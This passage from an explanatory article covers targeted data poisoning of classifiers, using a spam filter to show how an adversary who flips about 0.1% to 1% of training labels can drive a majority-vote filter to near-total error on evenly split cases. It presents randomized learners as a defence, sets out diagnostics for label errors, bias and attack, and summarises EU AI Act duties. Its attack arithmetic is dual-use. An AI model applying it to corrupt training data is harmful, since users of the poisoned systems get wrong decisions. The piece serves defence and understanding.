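The problem is worse if no candidate rule is perfect. Suppose a filter can't tell certain newsletters apart, and recipients are evenly divided about whether they are spam. The filter follows the majority of 10,000 labels. Without tampering, it is wrong half the time, as any filter would be. The number of "spam" labels falls within 100 of 5,000 in about 95% of samples. An adversary who knows how the next recipient will label a newsletter can therefore change 100 labels to the opposite of that recipient's, and the filter will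 be wrong about 98% of the time.

With a million newsletters, 1,000 changes have the same effect, so the share needed falls from 1% to 0.1%. It keeps falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner, which always gives the same answer for the same data, has a weakness of this kind. A sensible filter answers "legitimate" if every label is "legitimate" and "spam" if every label is "spam". As the true share of spam rises from 0% to 100%, the chance that the filter answers "spam" rises smoothly from zero to one, so at some point it must be one half. At that point, nearly every sample is relatively few changes away from one that would produce the other answer.

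So few corrupted labels can cause near-total error in a filter that follows the majority only where opinion is almost evenly split. An adversary with 0.1% of the labels can't do this to an email that nine recipients in ten call spam. Hanneke and colleagues also draw a more modest main theorem from the proof, that the error is at least about twice that of the best rule.

Choosing labels at random removes the weakness. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that picks about 1/η labels at random and follows their majority. With η = 1%, it picks 100 of the 10,000 newsletter labels. On average, only one of the adversary's 100 changes is in the sample, where chance already moves the count by about five. The filter's error rises from 50% to about 58%, instead of 98%. However, the smaller sample is more likely to miss the true majority.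 If 60% of recipients call the newsletters spam, a sample of 100 gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time, whereas the full 10,000 labels practically never would.

For richer sets of rules, the learner chooses a rule at random, giving lower probability to rules that get more training examples wrong. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the extra error is proportional to √(d × η), and no learner can do better, even with a larger sample. Because the constants in the proof are large, the upper limit on the extra error falls below 100% only when d × η is a few millionths or less. The theorem therefore describes how the error grows but gives no practical guarantee about its size.

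The random choice doesn't have to stay secret. The filter can draw one number between 0 and 1 and answer correctly if that number is below its probability of being correct. In the newsletter example, the attack lowers this probability from 50% to 42%. An adversary who sees the number can change the answer only when it falls between 0.42 and 0.50, which happens 8% of the time. This works because the adversary has to choose the kind of mail before the draw.

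All of these are worst cases over every possible stream of mail. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) instead works from an actual dataset. For classifiers that add up weighted features, it computes upper and lower bounds on how many labels must be changed to alter the answer on one chosen input.

### Choosing a remedy

When the firm finds that "invoice" has become a sign of spam, it has to choose a remedy before it knows the cause, and a remedy that works for one cause can do nothing about another.

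| Cause | More emails from the same source | Emails from a different source | A limit on each account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Usually restores the right verdict | Helps about as much | Little effect |
| Dataset bias | Makes the filter surer of its mistake | Helps if the source resembles the firm's own mail | No effect if all accounts share the bias |
| Attack | No help if the adversary's share stays the same | Helps until the adversary reaches that source | Helps until the adversary has enough accounts |

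The firm can use the same comparisons to find the cause. Relabelling a few hundred emails by hand reveals wrong labels, and a fresh sample of the firm's own mail reveals bias. Sorting the reports by account shows whether a few people supplied most of the invoice spam.

None of this proves intent, but the immediate repair doesn't require proof. If one customer's 23 scams have outweighed everything else the firm knows about invoices, the filter should give them less weight, whether or not the customer is honest. Intent matters afterwards, because a rival will look for a way around the correction.

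### Bias and poisoning in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets separate duties on bias and poisoning for developers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include programs that screen job applicants, decide on school admissions or assess whether people can repay a loan, but not ordinary spam filters.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data quality, whatever the cause of a defect. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must address any they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must also record where their data came from, which can help uncover attacks.

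Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article does not specify a method or how many planted examples a system must withstand. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning after deployment to reduce the risk of feedback loops.

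The division is less clear for the supplier who deliberately leaves invoices out of a dataset. The firm hired that supplier, so whether the supplier counts as an unauthorised third party is debatable. Article 10 would still apply to a high-risk system trained on the data, because the data would be unrepresentative whatever the supplier intended.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July. The law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
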